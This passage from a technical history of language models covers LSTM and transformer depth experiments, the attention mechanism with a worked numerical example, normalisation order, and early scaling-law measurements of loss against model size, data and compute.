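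Raising the arithmetic per word 16-fold, while keeping the parameters at a little over 4 billion, also lowered perplexity on the benchmark, from 34.1 to 28.0. The large two-layer LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues used slightly more arithmetic per word than the better of these two models and had a perplexity of 34.7 after the same ten passes through the data. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, so by early 2017 at least one group was planning for much larger models.

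### Where extra layers stopped helping

These networks were wide but not deep. Shazeer and colleagues compared two LSTMs that used roughly the same amount of computation, and the one with a single layer of 2,048 units had a lower perplexity (44.7) than the one with four layers of 512 units (46.0).

Researchers in machine translation had tried harder to use depth. Their networks had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, cite an earlier system in which each additional LSTM layer had lowered perplexity by nearly 10 per cent. But in their own experience with large translation tasks, plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. They thought vanishing and exploding gradients were the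 likely cause, and added residual connections, which let them use eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. They spread each copy of this network over eight GPUs to train it at a reasonable speed.

Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) studied depth more systematically in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, as part of experiments that used more than 250,000 GPU hours. They translated English into German with gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and ran every configuration four times from different random starting values. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The baseline had two encoder layers and two decoder layers, and every other row changes only the part named.

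| Network | Mean BLEU | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.78 | 21.83 |
| 4-layer encoder | 21.85 | 22.23 |
| 8-layer encoder | 21.32 | 21.51 |
| 8-layer encoder, residual connections | 19.23 | 21.97 |
| 4-layer decoder | 22.37 | 22.51 |
| 4-layer decoder, residual connections | 17.48 | 17.82 |
| 8-layer decoder | 1.42 | 1.66 |
| 8-layer decoder, residual connections | 16.99 | 17.47 |

Britz and colleagues found no clear evidence that an encoder needs more than two layers. Half of the encoder layers read the sentence forwards and half backwards, so the eight-layer version was four layers deep in each direction. A four-layer decoder was slightly better than a two-layer one, but a plain eight-layer decoder learned almost nothing. Residual connections helped the eight-layer decoder only partly and made the four-layer one much worse. Connecting every layer to all the later ones worked better,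 but the eight-layer decoder's score of 20.97 was still below the baseline. Many of the deep runs with residual connections diverged, meaning the loss grew out of control instead of settling.

This is hard to reconcile with the experience of Wu and colleagues, who relied on residual connections in a deeper network. The training settings may explain part of the difference. Britz and colleagues kept every setting except the feature under study, including the step size, at its value for the shallow baseline, and these values may not suit a deep network. They had expected the deeper models to perform better, and they took the results as a sign that researchers needed more reliable ways to train deep recurrent networks. As with the plain 56-layer image network, the failure to train was weak evidence of what a well-trained deep network could have done.

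For someone with a fixed budget, though, it was fairly clear that adding parameters was better than adding layers. Shazeer and colleagues took Google's translation system, reduced its encoder from nine layers to three (counting the two reading directions of the bottom layer separately) and its decoder from eight to two, and added mixture-of-experts layers. This raised the number of parameters from 278 million to 8.7 billion and cut the arithmetic per token by more than half. The shallower system scored 40.35 BLEU on English-to-French translation, compared with 39.22 for the original.

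Extra parameters didn't help everywhere. When Britz and colleagues lengthened the word vectors from 128 to 2,048 numbers, their model grew from 36 million to 187 million parameters, but its mean score rose only from 21.50 to 21.86. They saw no overfitting, so the network apparently made poor use of the longer vectors.

### Old designs with better tuning

Much of the published work on language models used a far smaller corpus, the Penn Treebank, which has about a million words. The usual version is also simpler than real text. It has no capital letters and almost no punctuation, the letter N replaces every number, and the vocabulary is limited to 10,000 words (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018, *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*).

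The record results published on this corpus seemed to come from better designs. In 2014 an LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 78.4. In 2016 a recurrent highway network, a newer design with ten processing steps per word, reached 65.4 with the same number of parameters. A design found by automated search, known as NAS, reached 64.0 with 25 million.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, repeated this comparison under equal conditions. They gave each design the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose its step size, dropout rates and a few other settings. The search took thousands of training runs, and the standard LSTM performed best.

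| Design | Layers | Penn Treebank, 10 million parameters | Penn Treebank, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| LSTM | 2 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| LSTM | 4 | 60.1 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 5 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 1 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

Even the one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters beat all the earlier records listed above. So the LSTM could achieve most of the improvement since 2014, from 78.4 to the low sixties, through better tuning and regularisation and by using the same word vectors for input and output, without a new recurrent design. Sharing the word vectors alone accounted for about 5 points. At 24 million parameters, the LSTM also did best on WikiText-2, a corpus of about 2 million words, with 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the highway network.

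Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models from different random starting values to estimate how much luck affected the scores, and concluded that a difference of 1.0 in perplexity was reliable on these corpora. Many of the differences between sizes and depths in the table are too small to be reliable by that standard. For example, going from 10 to 24 million parameters improved the one-layer LSTM by only 0.1. By contrast, doubling the LSTM parameters had lowered perplexity by 9 to 11 per cent on the One Billion Word Benchmark.

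The reason is probably overfitting, since the larger networks have more than 20 parameters for every word of the Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues removed one form of dropout, the perplexity (lower is better) of the best 24-million-parameter LSTM, which had four layers, rose from 58.3 to 64.5. That of the best 10-million-parameter LSTM, which had one layer, rose only from 59.6 to 61.2, so the larger and deeper network became the worse one. A researcher working on this corpus would see that size helped very little with good regularisation and did harm with poor regularisation. Jozefowicz and colleagues had already complained in 2016 that overfitting dominated the Penn Treebank but was not the main limitation of language modelling in general, and that many ideas that worked on small corpora failed on larger ones.

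The evidence against new designs was weaker on larger datasets. On enwik8, 100 million characters of Wikipedia, Melis and colleagues had enough compute for only 14 passes through the text, about a tenth as many as the highway network's creators had used. The LSTM and the highway network tied at 1.30 bits per character, slightly worse than the published highway result of 1.27. But the following year Merity and colleagues trained an ordinary three-layer LSTM to 1.232, better than the 1.245 of a specialised design of the same size. Anyone who had followed these results had good reason to distrust new claims of a better architecture, including those made for the transformer.

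### How far to trust a list of records

Published records rarely isolate the cause of an improvement. Perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark fell from 51.3 to 30.0 through a combination of larger recurrent layers, dropout, long training, and the switch to LSTMs, which Jozefowicz and colleagues credited with about 5 points for models of similar size. Training time alone could lower perplexity considerably. Their large two-layer LSTM reached 34.7 after 10 passes through the data and 30.6 after 100.

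Selective reporting is harder to correct for, because researchers have little reason to publish failed runs. Britz and colleagues trained an eight-layer residual encoder four times. Its best run scored 21.97, above every run of the two-layer baseline, but only one of the four runs converged, and the mean was 19.23. A paper that reported only the best run would have counted as evidence for depth. Comparisons within a single study that changes one thing at a time are more trustworthy. Hestness and colleagues began to publish series of such comparisons for data and model size in 2017.

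Record results also depend on hardware, and recurrent networks used it badly because reading one token at a time leaves much of a GPU idle. Merity and colleagues compared the LSTM with a quasi-recurrent network, which does most of its work on all tokens at once and only a small amount of computation in sequence. On WikiText-103, which has 103 million words, a training step took 726 milliseconds with the LSTM and 233 with the quasi-recurrent network. They trained the faster network on one GPU for 12 hours and reached a perplexity of 33.0, when the best earlier result they listed was 37.2. The simpler sequential step made the network less accurate on text split into characters. On enwik8 it reached 1.336 bits per character against 1.232 for an LSTM, though it also had only about half as many parameters.

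## How the transformer works and how its first deep versions performed

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network without the recurrence that made LSTMs slow to train on GPUs. The transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once. Translation systems already used attention, which lets one position take information directly from any other, but almost always alongside a recurrent network. The transformer uses only attention to move information between positions.

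The 2017 transformer had an encoder and a decoder, like the recurrent translation systems. Most later language models keep only the decoder, without the part that takes in the source sentence. This decoder is a stack of layers with the same structure but different parameters. Each layer has an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network.

### From tokens to vectors

The network stores a learned vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. In the standard 2017 model, these vectors had a width of 512, so "ferry" became a list of 512 numbers.

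That list is the same wherever "ferry" occurs, and an average comes out the same in whatever order one adds things up. Attention by itself would therefore have trouble telling "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". To supply the order, the network adds a second vector that depends only on the position:

number 2i = sin(position / 10000^(2i/512))

number 2i + 1 = cos(position / 10000^(2i/512))

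The first pair of numbers repeats about every six positions and the last pair only about every 60,000, so they work rather like the hands of a clock. The exact formula hardly matters, since the translation score changed only from 25.8 to 25.7 BLEU when Vaswani and colleagues let the network learn its position vectors instead.

### Attention with three tokens

The attention step multiplies each position's vector x by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. The query of one position and the key of another determine how much the first takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. The score for a pair of positions is

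score = (q · k) / √d_k,

where q · k is the dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) and d_k is the length of the query and key vectors.

Suppose a model has been given "The ferry left" and is computing the new vector for "left". Let d_k be 4, and let the query of "left" be (1, 2, 0, 1). The numbers in this example, including the keys and values, are invented.

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with the query | Score | Weight |
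|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| ferry | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 10) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| left | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (10, 10) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Here e^0, e^2 and e^1 are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weight on "ferry" is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. The output is the weighted average of the values:

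0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10) = (3.3, 9.1).

Most of it comes from "ferry", the subject of the verb. During training, gradient descent finds the matrices that produce such weights, and nobody programs the concept of a subject into the network.

If one stacks the queries of all the positions as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values likewise as K and V, the whole calculation becomes

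Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d_k) V.

QK^T is a table of every query's dot product with every key, and the softmax works on each row separately.

Dividing by √d_k keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. If the numbers in q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. In the 2017 model d_k was 64, so a typical dot product would be about 8 in size. Without the division, a difference of 8 between two scores would make one weight about 3,000 times the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradient through the softmax would then be too small for the network to learn well.

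A model learning to predict "left" from "The ferry" must not use information from "left". The causal mask ensures this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. If the query of "ferry" is (0, 0, 2, 1), its scores with the three keys are 1, 0 and 1. The mask removes the last score, so the weights are 0.73 on "The", 0.27 on "ferry" and 0 on "left". With the mask, the model can learn from 1,000 valid predictions in a single pass over a text of 1,000 tokens.

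A single weighted average can blur information that should stay separate, such as a verb's subject from one place and a date from another. The 2017 model therefore ran eight attention calculations, called heads, side by side in every layer, each with its own smaller matrices and vectors of 64 numbers. It joined the eight outputs into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplied that by another matrix. Using eight heads takes about as much computation as using one full-width head, but it scored 25.8 BLEU, compared with 24.9 for the single head. A version with 32 very narrow heads scored 25.4.

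### The rest of the layer

After attention has combined information from different positions, the feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2.

The first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second matrix brings the vector back to 512. Every position in a layer uses the same W_1 and W_2.

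There is a residual connection around the attention step and another around the feed-forward network. The original design then applied layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the numbers in a vector and divides by their standard deviation, so that (1, 1, 5, 5) becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). Two learned vectors then rescale and shift the result. Each half of the layer, or sub-layer, therefore computes

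new x = LayerNorm(x + F(x)),

where F is either attention or the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model multiplies each vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into the probabilities for the next token.

### What changes when the recurrence goes

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with a recurrent layer on three counts, for a text of n tokens and vectors of width d.

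| | Self-attention | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per layer | proportional to n² × d | proportional to n × d² |
| Steps that must run in sequence | constant | proportional to n |
| Longest path between two positions | constant | proportional to n |

By the first count, self-attention takes fewer operations than a recurrent layer when the number of tokens, n, is smaller than the width, d. For a 50-token sentence and a width of 512, n² × d is about 1.3 million and n × d² is about 13 million. But this comparison makes the transformer look somewhat more efficient than it is, because n² × d covers only the scores and the weighted averages. A transformer also multiplies by weight matrices, which takes a number of operations proportional to n × d².

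The number of sequential steps matters more in practice. A recurrent layer must process 1,000 tokens in 1,000 steps, one after another, whereas a self-attention layer needs the same small number of steps for 1,000 tokens as for ten. A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once and is most efficient when multiplying large matrices. The transformer gives it all the tokens of a text as one matrix. A recurrent network can process many separate texts in parallel instead, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits how many, especially when the texts are long.

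This parallelism requires the whole text to be available, as it is in training. When a transformer generates new text, it still has to produce each token before it can predict the next. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their goals for later research.

Path length affects how easily a network learns relations between distant words. In "The flights the airline was canceling were full", an LSTM predicting "were" has to carry the information that "flights" is plural through every word in between, and the gradient has to travel back the same way. In a transformer, the position just before "were" can take that information from "flights" in one attention step, however far apart the words are. The layers still have to run in order, so gradients can still vanish across the depth of the network.

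The price is the table of scores, which has n² entries. For 1,024 tokens that is about a million per head in each layer, and a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. Whether this dominates the total cost depends on the width. By the estimates in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), the ratio of the length-dependent cost to the cost of multiplying by the weights is

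n / (12 × width).

At a width of 1,600, the length-dependent part of the computation is about 5 per cent as large as the rest for 1,024 tokens, and would be five times as large for 100,000. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested limiting attention to a neighbourhood of r tokens, which reduces the computation to r × n × d but lengthens the longest path to about n/r.

### Counting the parameters

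The size of a transformer follows from its depth and width. Attention has four matrices of width × width, namely one each for queries, keys and values (with all the heads put together) and one for combining the heads. That makes 4 × width². The feed-forward network usually expands the vector to four times its width and back, so it has two matrices of 4 × width² each, or 8 × width² in total. For the whole stack,

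N = 12 × layers × width².

Kaplan and colleagues use this formula for model size. It leaves out the embeddings and some much smaller terms.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The formula gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or about 1.47 billion parameters. Adding vectors for its 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions brings the total to 1.56 billion, about 1 per cent more than the 1.542 billion in the paper.

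By this formula, a 12-layer network of width 3,200 would have as many parameters as GPT-2, despite being a quarter as deep. An LSTM whose input and state have the same width has about 8 × width² weights per layer, fewer than a transformer of that width. So the transformer is not faster because it does less arithmetic per layer.

### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained two versions of the transformer, each with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. The base model had a width of 512 and 65 million parameters, while the big model had a width of 1,024 and 213 million parameters. They trained both on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences using eight GPUs, which took 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for the big one.

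| System | English–German BLEU | Estimated training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Convolutional network | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Recurrent system with mixture-of-experts layers | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| Google's recurrent system, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

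The base transformer beat even the ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks. It used about a seventh of the estimated training compute of a single copy of Google's recurrent system. The big transformer used about as much compute as that single copy and scored 3.8 points higher. On English to French, the big model was trained on 36 million sentence pairs and scored 41.8, using about a sixth of the recurrent system's compute. The base model scored 38.1 there, below the recurrent system's 39.92.

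Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation used in training by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each GPU's speed, rather than by counting the arithmetic each network needed. Time that a recurrent network wastes is therefore included in its total. This is reasonable for someone paying for the hardware, but readers cannot tell from the table whether an improvement comes from a better design or from better use of the GPU. The systems also differed in their tokens, regularisation and other training settings, and the history of the LSTM's tuning had shown that such differences can account for much of an apparent advance.

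Vaswani and colleagues also varied the base model's size. They measured these results on a separate development set, with perplexity per token.

| Change to the base model | Parameters | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 36 million | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| 4 layers | 50 million | 5.19 | 25.3 |
| None (6 layers) | 65 million | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 8 layers | 80 million | 4.88 | 25.5 |
| Feed-forward network twice as wide | 90 million | 4.75 | 26.2 |
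| Width doubled to 1,024, inner width of the feed-forward network unchanged | 168 million | 4.66 | 26.0 |

Going from two layers to four helped a lot, but going from six to eight barely lowered the perplexity, and the translations got slightly worse. Widening the feed-forward network worked better for about the same number of parameters. Differences of a few tenths of a BLEU point may be due to chance, and the eight-layer network might have done better with its own training settings. Still, a reader of this table had little reason to build a transformer with 50 layers.

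In "Attention Is All You Need", Vaswani and colleagues wrote that bigger models were better "as expected", but the advantages they claimed for the transformer were better translation and faster training. They also found that a four-layer version could work out the grammatical structure of English sentences nearly as well as the best specialised system. They planned to try images, audio and video, and to find forms of attention that needed less computation for long inputs. They did not predict how far the gains from size would go.

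### Deeper transformers that failed to train

The first attempts at much deeper transformers went badly. In *Training Deeper Neural Machine Translation Models with Transparent Attention*, Bapna, Chen and colleagues (2018) kept the decoder fixed and gave the encoder 6, 12, 16 or 20 layers. They did the same with a recurrent system built from LSTMs. The scores are for English-to-German translation.

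| Encoder layers | Transformer | Recurrent system |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27.26 | 26.63 |
| 12 | failed to train | 26.32 |
| 16 | failed to train | 26.49 |
| 20 | failed to train | 26.33 |

So in this experiment the recurrent system tolerated depth better, although the extra layers did not improve it. The transformer also depended more on its residual connections. Without them, even the six-layer transformer failed to train on this task, while the six-layer recurrent system lost only 0.26 points.

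During the failed runs, the gradient at the first encoder layer was small compared with the gradient at the last. Bapna and colleagues shortened the gradient's path to the early layers by letting the decoder use a learned weighted average of all the encoder layers instead of only the top one. With this change, a 16-layer encoder trained successfully, and its score showed that depth could help when the network trained. It reached 28.04, slightly better than the 27.94 of a six-layer transformer with more than twice as many parameters. A 20-layer encoder scored 27.96.

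### A 64-layer model of characters

In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018) trained much deeper transformers. As far as they knew, their largest was deeper than any earlier transformer. The models predicted individual characters in text8, a dataset of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, reduced to lowercase letters and spaces.

| Model | Parameters during training | Bits per character, text8 |
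|---|---|---|
| Best earlier recurrent networks | 45 million | 1.27 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 44 million | 1.18 |
| Transformer, 64 layers | 235 million | 1.13 |

The 12-layer result is good evidence for the architecture because the network's loss was 7 per cent lower than that of recurrent networks of about the same size. One recurrent network, which kept adjusting its weights while processing the test text, was more competitive. It scored 1.19 on text8, and on enwik8, which keeps the punctuation and markup, it scored 1.08, better than the 12-layer transformer's 1.11. The 64-layer transformer scored 1.06 on enwik8 without adjusting its weights during the test.

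The step from 12 layers to 64 is harder to interpret. It lowered the loss by another 4 per cent, but it also made the model five times as large. Both networks had a width of 512, so the parameter formula gives 38 million for the smaller and 201 million for the larger. About half of the remaining parameters are position vectors, since this design adds a new set at every layer, and nearly all the rest belong to prediction layers that the network uses only during training. The larger model also trained for up to 4 million steps rather than 8 million, with much stronger dropout. Without a shallow, wide model of 235 million parameters to compare it with, one can't tell how much of the gain came from depth.

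The larger network had more parameters than its training text had characters, so by the classical account it was at risk of overfitting. With a dropout rate of 55 per cent, it still predicted held-out text better than the smaller network.

Al-Rfou and colleagues found that networks of more than ten layers learned slowly and predicted poorly. They solved this with auxiliary losses, computed on extra predictions that the network made only during training. Intermediate layers also had to predict the next character, so the gradient could reach them without passing through all the layers above. The researchers dropped these predictions one layer at a time from the bottom up, so that only the top layer's remained halfway through training. The network also predicted the character after next and, like recurrent language models, made predictions at every position in the text instead of only at the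 end.

Al-Rfou and colleagues then removed each addition in turn from the 64-layer model and measured the loss on the development set. The full model's loss was 1.062 bits per character. It rose to 2.482 without the predictions at every position, to 1.158 without those from the middle layers, and to only 1.068 without the prediction of the character after next. The full model's test loss was about 0.07 higher than its development loss. If that gap is typical, the version without middle-layer predictions would have scored about 1.23 on the test, worse than the 12-layer network. They didn't retune the settings for each of these runs, though, so this may exaggerate how much the extra predictions mattered.

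They also checked whether the model could use distant text. They replaced a name in a passage with the invented "zjakdmu bmijwxn" and repeated it 434 characters later. The model did not predict the first "z", but it then ranked each remaining letter of "zjakdmu" as the most likely, which it could only have done by copying from the earlier occurrence. Longer context also reduced the average test loss, from 1.34 bits with 32 characters to 1.13 with 512, but 1,024 characters brought no further improvement.

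The advantage didn't extend to every corpus. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, where the sentences are shuffled and there is no long context to use, the 64-layer model's perplexity was equivalent to 40.6 per word. A word-level LSTM by Jozefowicz and colleagues had reached 30.0 two years earlier.

Such a deep stack also turned out to be unnecessary, because better use of context improved the score more than the extra layers did. Transformer-XL, a 2019 design that can use stored vectors from earlier text, scored 0.993 on enwik8 with 277 million parameters, according to *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019). *AlgebraNets* (2020) reports 0.99 for a narrower Transformer-XL with 24 layers, 40 fewer than the earlier stack, and only 69 million parameters.

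### Moving the normalisation

A small change to the order of operations made deep transformers much easier to train without auxiliary losses. The original design normalises after each residual addition. The alternative is to normalise the input to each sub-layer and leave the direct path alone:

original: new x = LayerNorm(x + F(x))

alternative: new x = x + F(LayerNorm(x))

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation*, explain the difference by following the gradient. In the original design, it passes through a normalisation at every sub-layer on its way down, so the gradient at a low layer contains the product

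LN_1′ × LN_2′ × … × LN_L′,

where each factor is the derivative of one normalisation. It also contains the product of the factors 1 + F′ from the residual connections. A 20-layer encoder has 40 sub-layers. If each normalisation multiplied the signal by 0.8 and the other factors were close to 1, about 0.0001 of it would reach the bottom. In the alternative design, the output is the input plus the sum of all the corrections, so the derivative is 1 plus a sum of terms, and the gradient regains the direct path that residual connections gave it in image networks.

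Their experiments used the English–German translation task.

| Encoder | Normalising after | Normalising before |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, 62 million parameters | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| 20 layers, 106 million parameters | failed to train | 28.9 |
| 6 layers, twice as wide, 211 million parameters | 28.8 | 28.7 |

At six layers the original order was slightly better, which may be why the problem was easy to overlook. At 20 layers only the new order worked, and the deep network matched a wide one with twice as many parameters. Plain stacks got worse beyond 20 layers, but Wang and colleagues reached 29.3 BLEU with 30 layers by adding learned connections from every layer to all later ones. Going deeper than that brought no more benefit. Extra decoder layers helped much less, raising BLEU from 27.33 with six to 27.42 with eight.

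Normalising first also removes the need for a warm-up, a delicate stage of training in which the step size starts near zero and rises over several thousand updates. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained the original transformer to translate German into English. It scored about 34 BLEU with a warm-up and 8.45 without one. When they put the normalisation first, the model reached about 34 without a warm-up.

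Their analysis of freshly initialised networks offers a reason. In the original design, gradients near the output are large regardless of depth, so full-sized steps at the start destabilise training. In the alternative, every layer adds to x and nothing scales it back down, so x grows with depth. A final normalisation after the last layer divides by this larger size, which shrinks the gradients by a factor of about the square root of the number of layers.

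Researchers don't fully agree on why the original order fails. Wang and colleagues blamed vanishing gradients because the gradients in the lowest layers of their failed encoder approached zero. But *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) derives that, at the start of training, gradients in the original design vanish only in the decoder. *Very Deep Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) cites evidence that the original order can outperform the new one when trained well. The new order also gives the early layers much larger gradients than the late ones. *NormFormer* (2021) adds three more normalisation steps per layer to correct this imbalance, and reports lower perplexity in models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

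Normalisation seems to matter mostly for training. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removed every normalisation layer from trained GPT-2 models, with some further training to let the other parameters adapt. The loss of the largest model rose by only 0.03.

GPT-2 used the new order. Radford and colleagues also divided the initial weights of the residual layers by the square root of the number of such layers, to offset the buildup of x with depth. They trained four sizes of the model on 40 gigabytes of web pages, with Wikipedia removed, and tested them on standard corpora that the models had not been trained on.

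| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits per character, text8 | Perplexity, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 768 | 117 million | 1.17 | 37.50 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 345 million | 1.06 | 26.37 |
| 36 | 1,280 | 762 million | 1.02 | 22.05 |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 million | 0.98 | 17.48 |

The 24-layer model already did better on text8 than the 64-layer network that Al-Rfou and colleagues had trained on that corpus, but the 24-layer model had trained on several hundred times as much text. Depth and width increased together across the four models, so their results are evidence that size helps, but they don't isolate the effect of depth. All four models underfitted their training text, and their held-out perplexity was still falling when Radford and colleagues stopped training.

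## Experiments that measured loss against model size, data and compute

GPT-2's four sizes were enough to suggest that larger models did better, but not to establish a formula. To find one, other groups trained dozens or hundreds of networks in experiments with much the same design. Researchers choose a kind of network and a dataset, train many versions that differ in one quantity, such as the number of parameters, and measure each version's loss on the same held-out data. They try to keep everything else plentiful so that, for example, the largest models don't run short of text. They then fit a curve to the results. The best test of the curve is whether it predicts the loss of a run larger than any used to fit it.

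In these experiments, researchers may retune the step size and other settings for every network or keep them fixed, and they can count a network's parameters and arithmetic in more than one way. Differences in these choices later explained most of a disagreement about how to train large models.

### Learning curves for recurrent networks

Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, varied the amount of data. They divided each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that did best on held-out data for each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields they tried, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The last column gives the increase in data that would halve the error if the trend continued.

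| Task | Network | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTM or recurrent highway network | −0.066 | 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway network | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | LSTM with attention | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Two recurrent designs | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | Residual network | −0.309 | 9 times |

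The error is the loss for the two language-model rows and the share of wrong answers for the others. Most of the exponents fall between about −0.07 and −0.35, but one was −0.488, for a lenient image score that accepts the right class anywhere among five guesses. Language had the flattest curves, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need much more data to improve significantly.

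None of these language models was a transformer, so researchers had measured smooth scaling before transformer language models were common. The design of the network hardly affected the exponent. Among word models, LSTMs with two and four layers and a recurrent highway network all had almost exactly the same exponent, although the four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5 per cent less accurate than the two-layer ones. Changing the training algorithm shifted the curve for character models by about 5 per cent but didn't change its exponent. Hestness and colleagues therefore suggested comparing designs on small datasets, because the better one should keep its proportional lead as the data grows. They had found nothing that changed the exponent within a field, but something they hadn't tested might.

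The straight line didn't cover the whole range. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image networks did little better than guessing. A network of fixed size also stopped improving when it ran out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. With the largest amounts of text, the loss drifted above the line, but larger batches and step sizes usually closed much of the gap. A batch is the text that the training program processes before each update of the parameters. Without retuning these settings, an experimenter might have concluded that the gains were running out.

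### One formula for size and data

The Baidu curves relate error to data, with the best model size found by search at every point. Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to predict the error for any combination of model size and data without such a search. They kept the training settings fixed, shrank each language model by up to 4,096 times and its training text by up to 32 times, and trained a network for every combination. Two of the three language models were LSTMs, and the third was a Transformer-XL with 41 million parameters. Writing N for the number of parameters and D for the amount of data, the core of their formula is

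loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. If the data stays fixed while the model grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at E + B/D^β. The full formula has a further adjustment for models that are so tiny, or trained on so little data, that their predictions are no better than guesses.

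Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted the formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then used it to predict the results of larger runs. On WikiText-103 and ImageNet, the mean and standard deviation of the relative error were under 5 per cent. That is accurate enough to show the general shape of the curve. But doubling the size of a transformer also reduces its loss by about 5 per cent, so the formula couldn't have shown whether a particular doubling was worthwhile.

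### The transformer measurements of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues carried out the first such study of transformer language models over a very wide range. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The parameter formula implies that the smallest had a single layer of width 8. They trained the models on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A standard run made 250,000 updates on batches of about half a million tokens, or nearly six passes through the full collection.

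They fitted a separate power law for each quantity, under conditions where the other two did not limit the model's performance. In the last row, C is in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP).

| Quantity | Loss in nats per token | Fall in loss from doubling | Fall from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% | 9,100 times |
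| Tokens of data, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Training compute, C | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% | 1 million times |

The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no meaning of their own. The exponents determine how quickly loss falls with scale. For example, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.949, a fall of about 5 per cent.

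For a given number of parameters, the network's depth and width made little difference within wide limits. The gains also carried over to books and Wikipedia, where the loss was somewhat higher than on the web pages but fell in parallel with it. The one visible irregularity was a bump in the compute curve where the best network changed from one layer to two, and Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of that fit. They saw no sign of the line bending at the upper end.

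### Why steady gains are also diminishing returns

These are the losses that the formula for parameters gives at five sizes. The last is larger than any model in the study.

| Parameters | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 55 |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 29 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 7.3 |

Each row has a loss 16 per cent lower than the one before, but the absolute gain shrinks, as with any such power law. Adding 9 million parameters in the first step lowers the loss by about 0.6 nats, while adding 9 billion in the last step lowers it by about 0.4.

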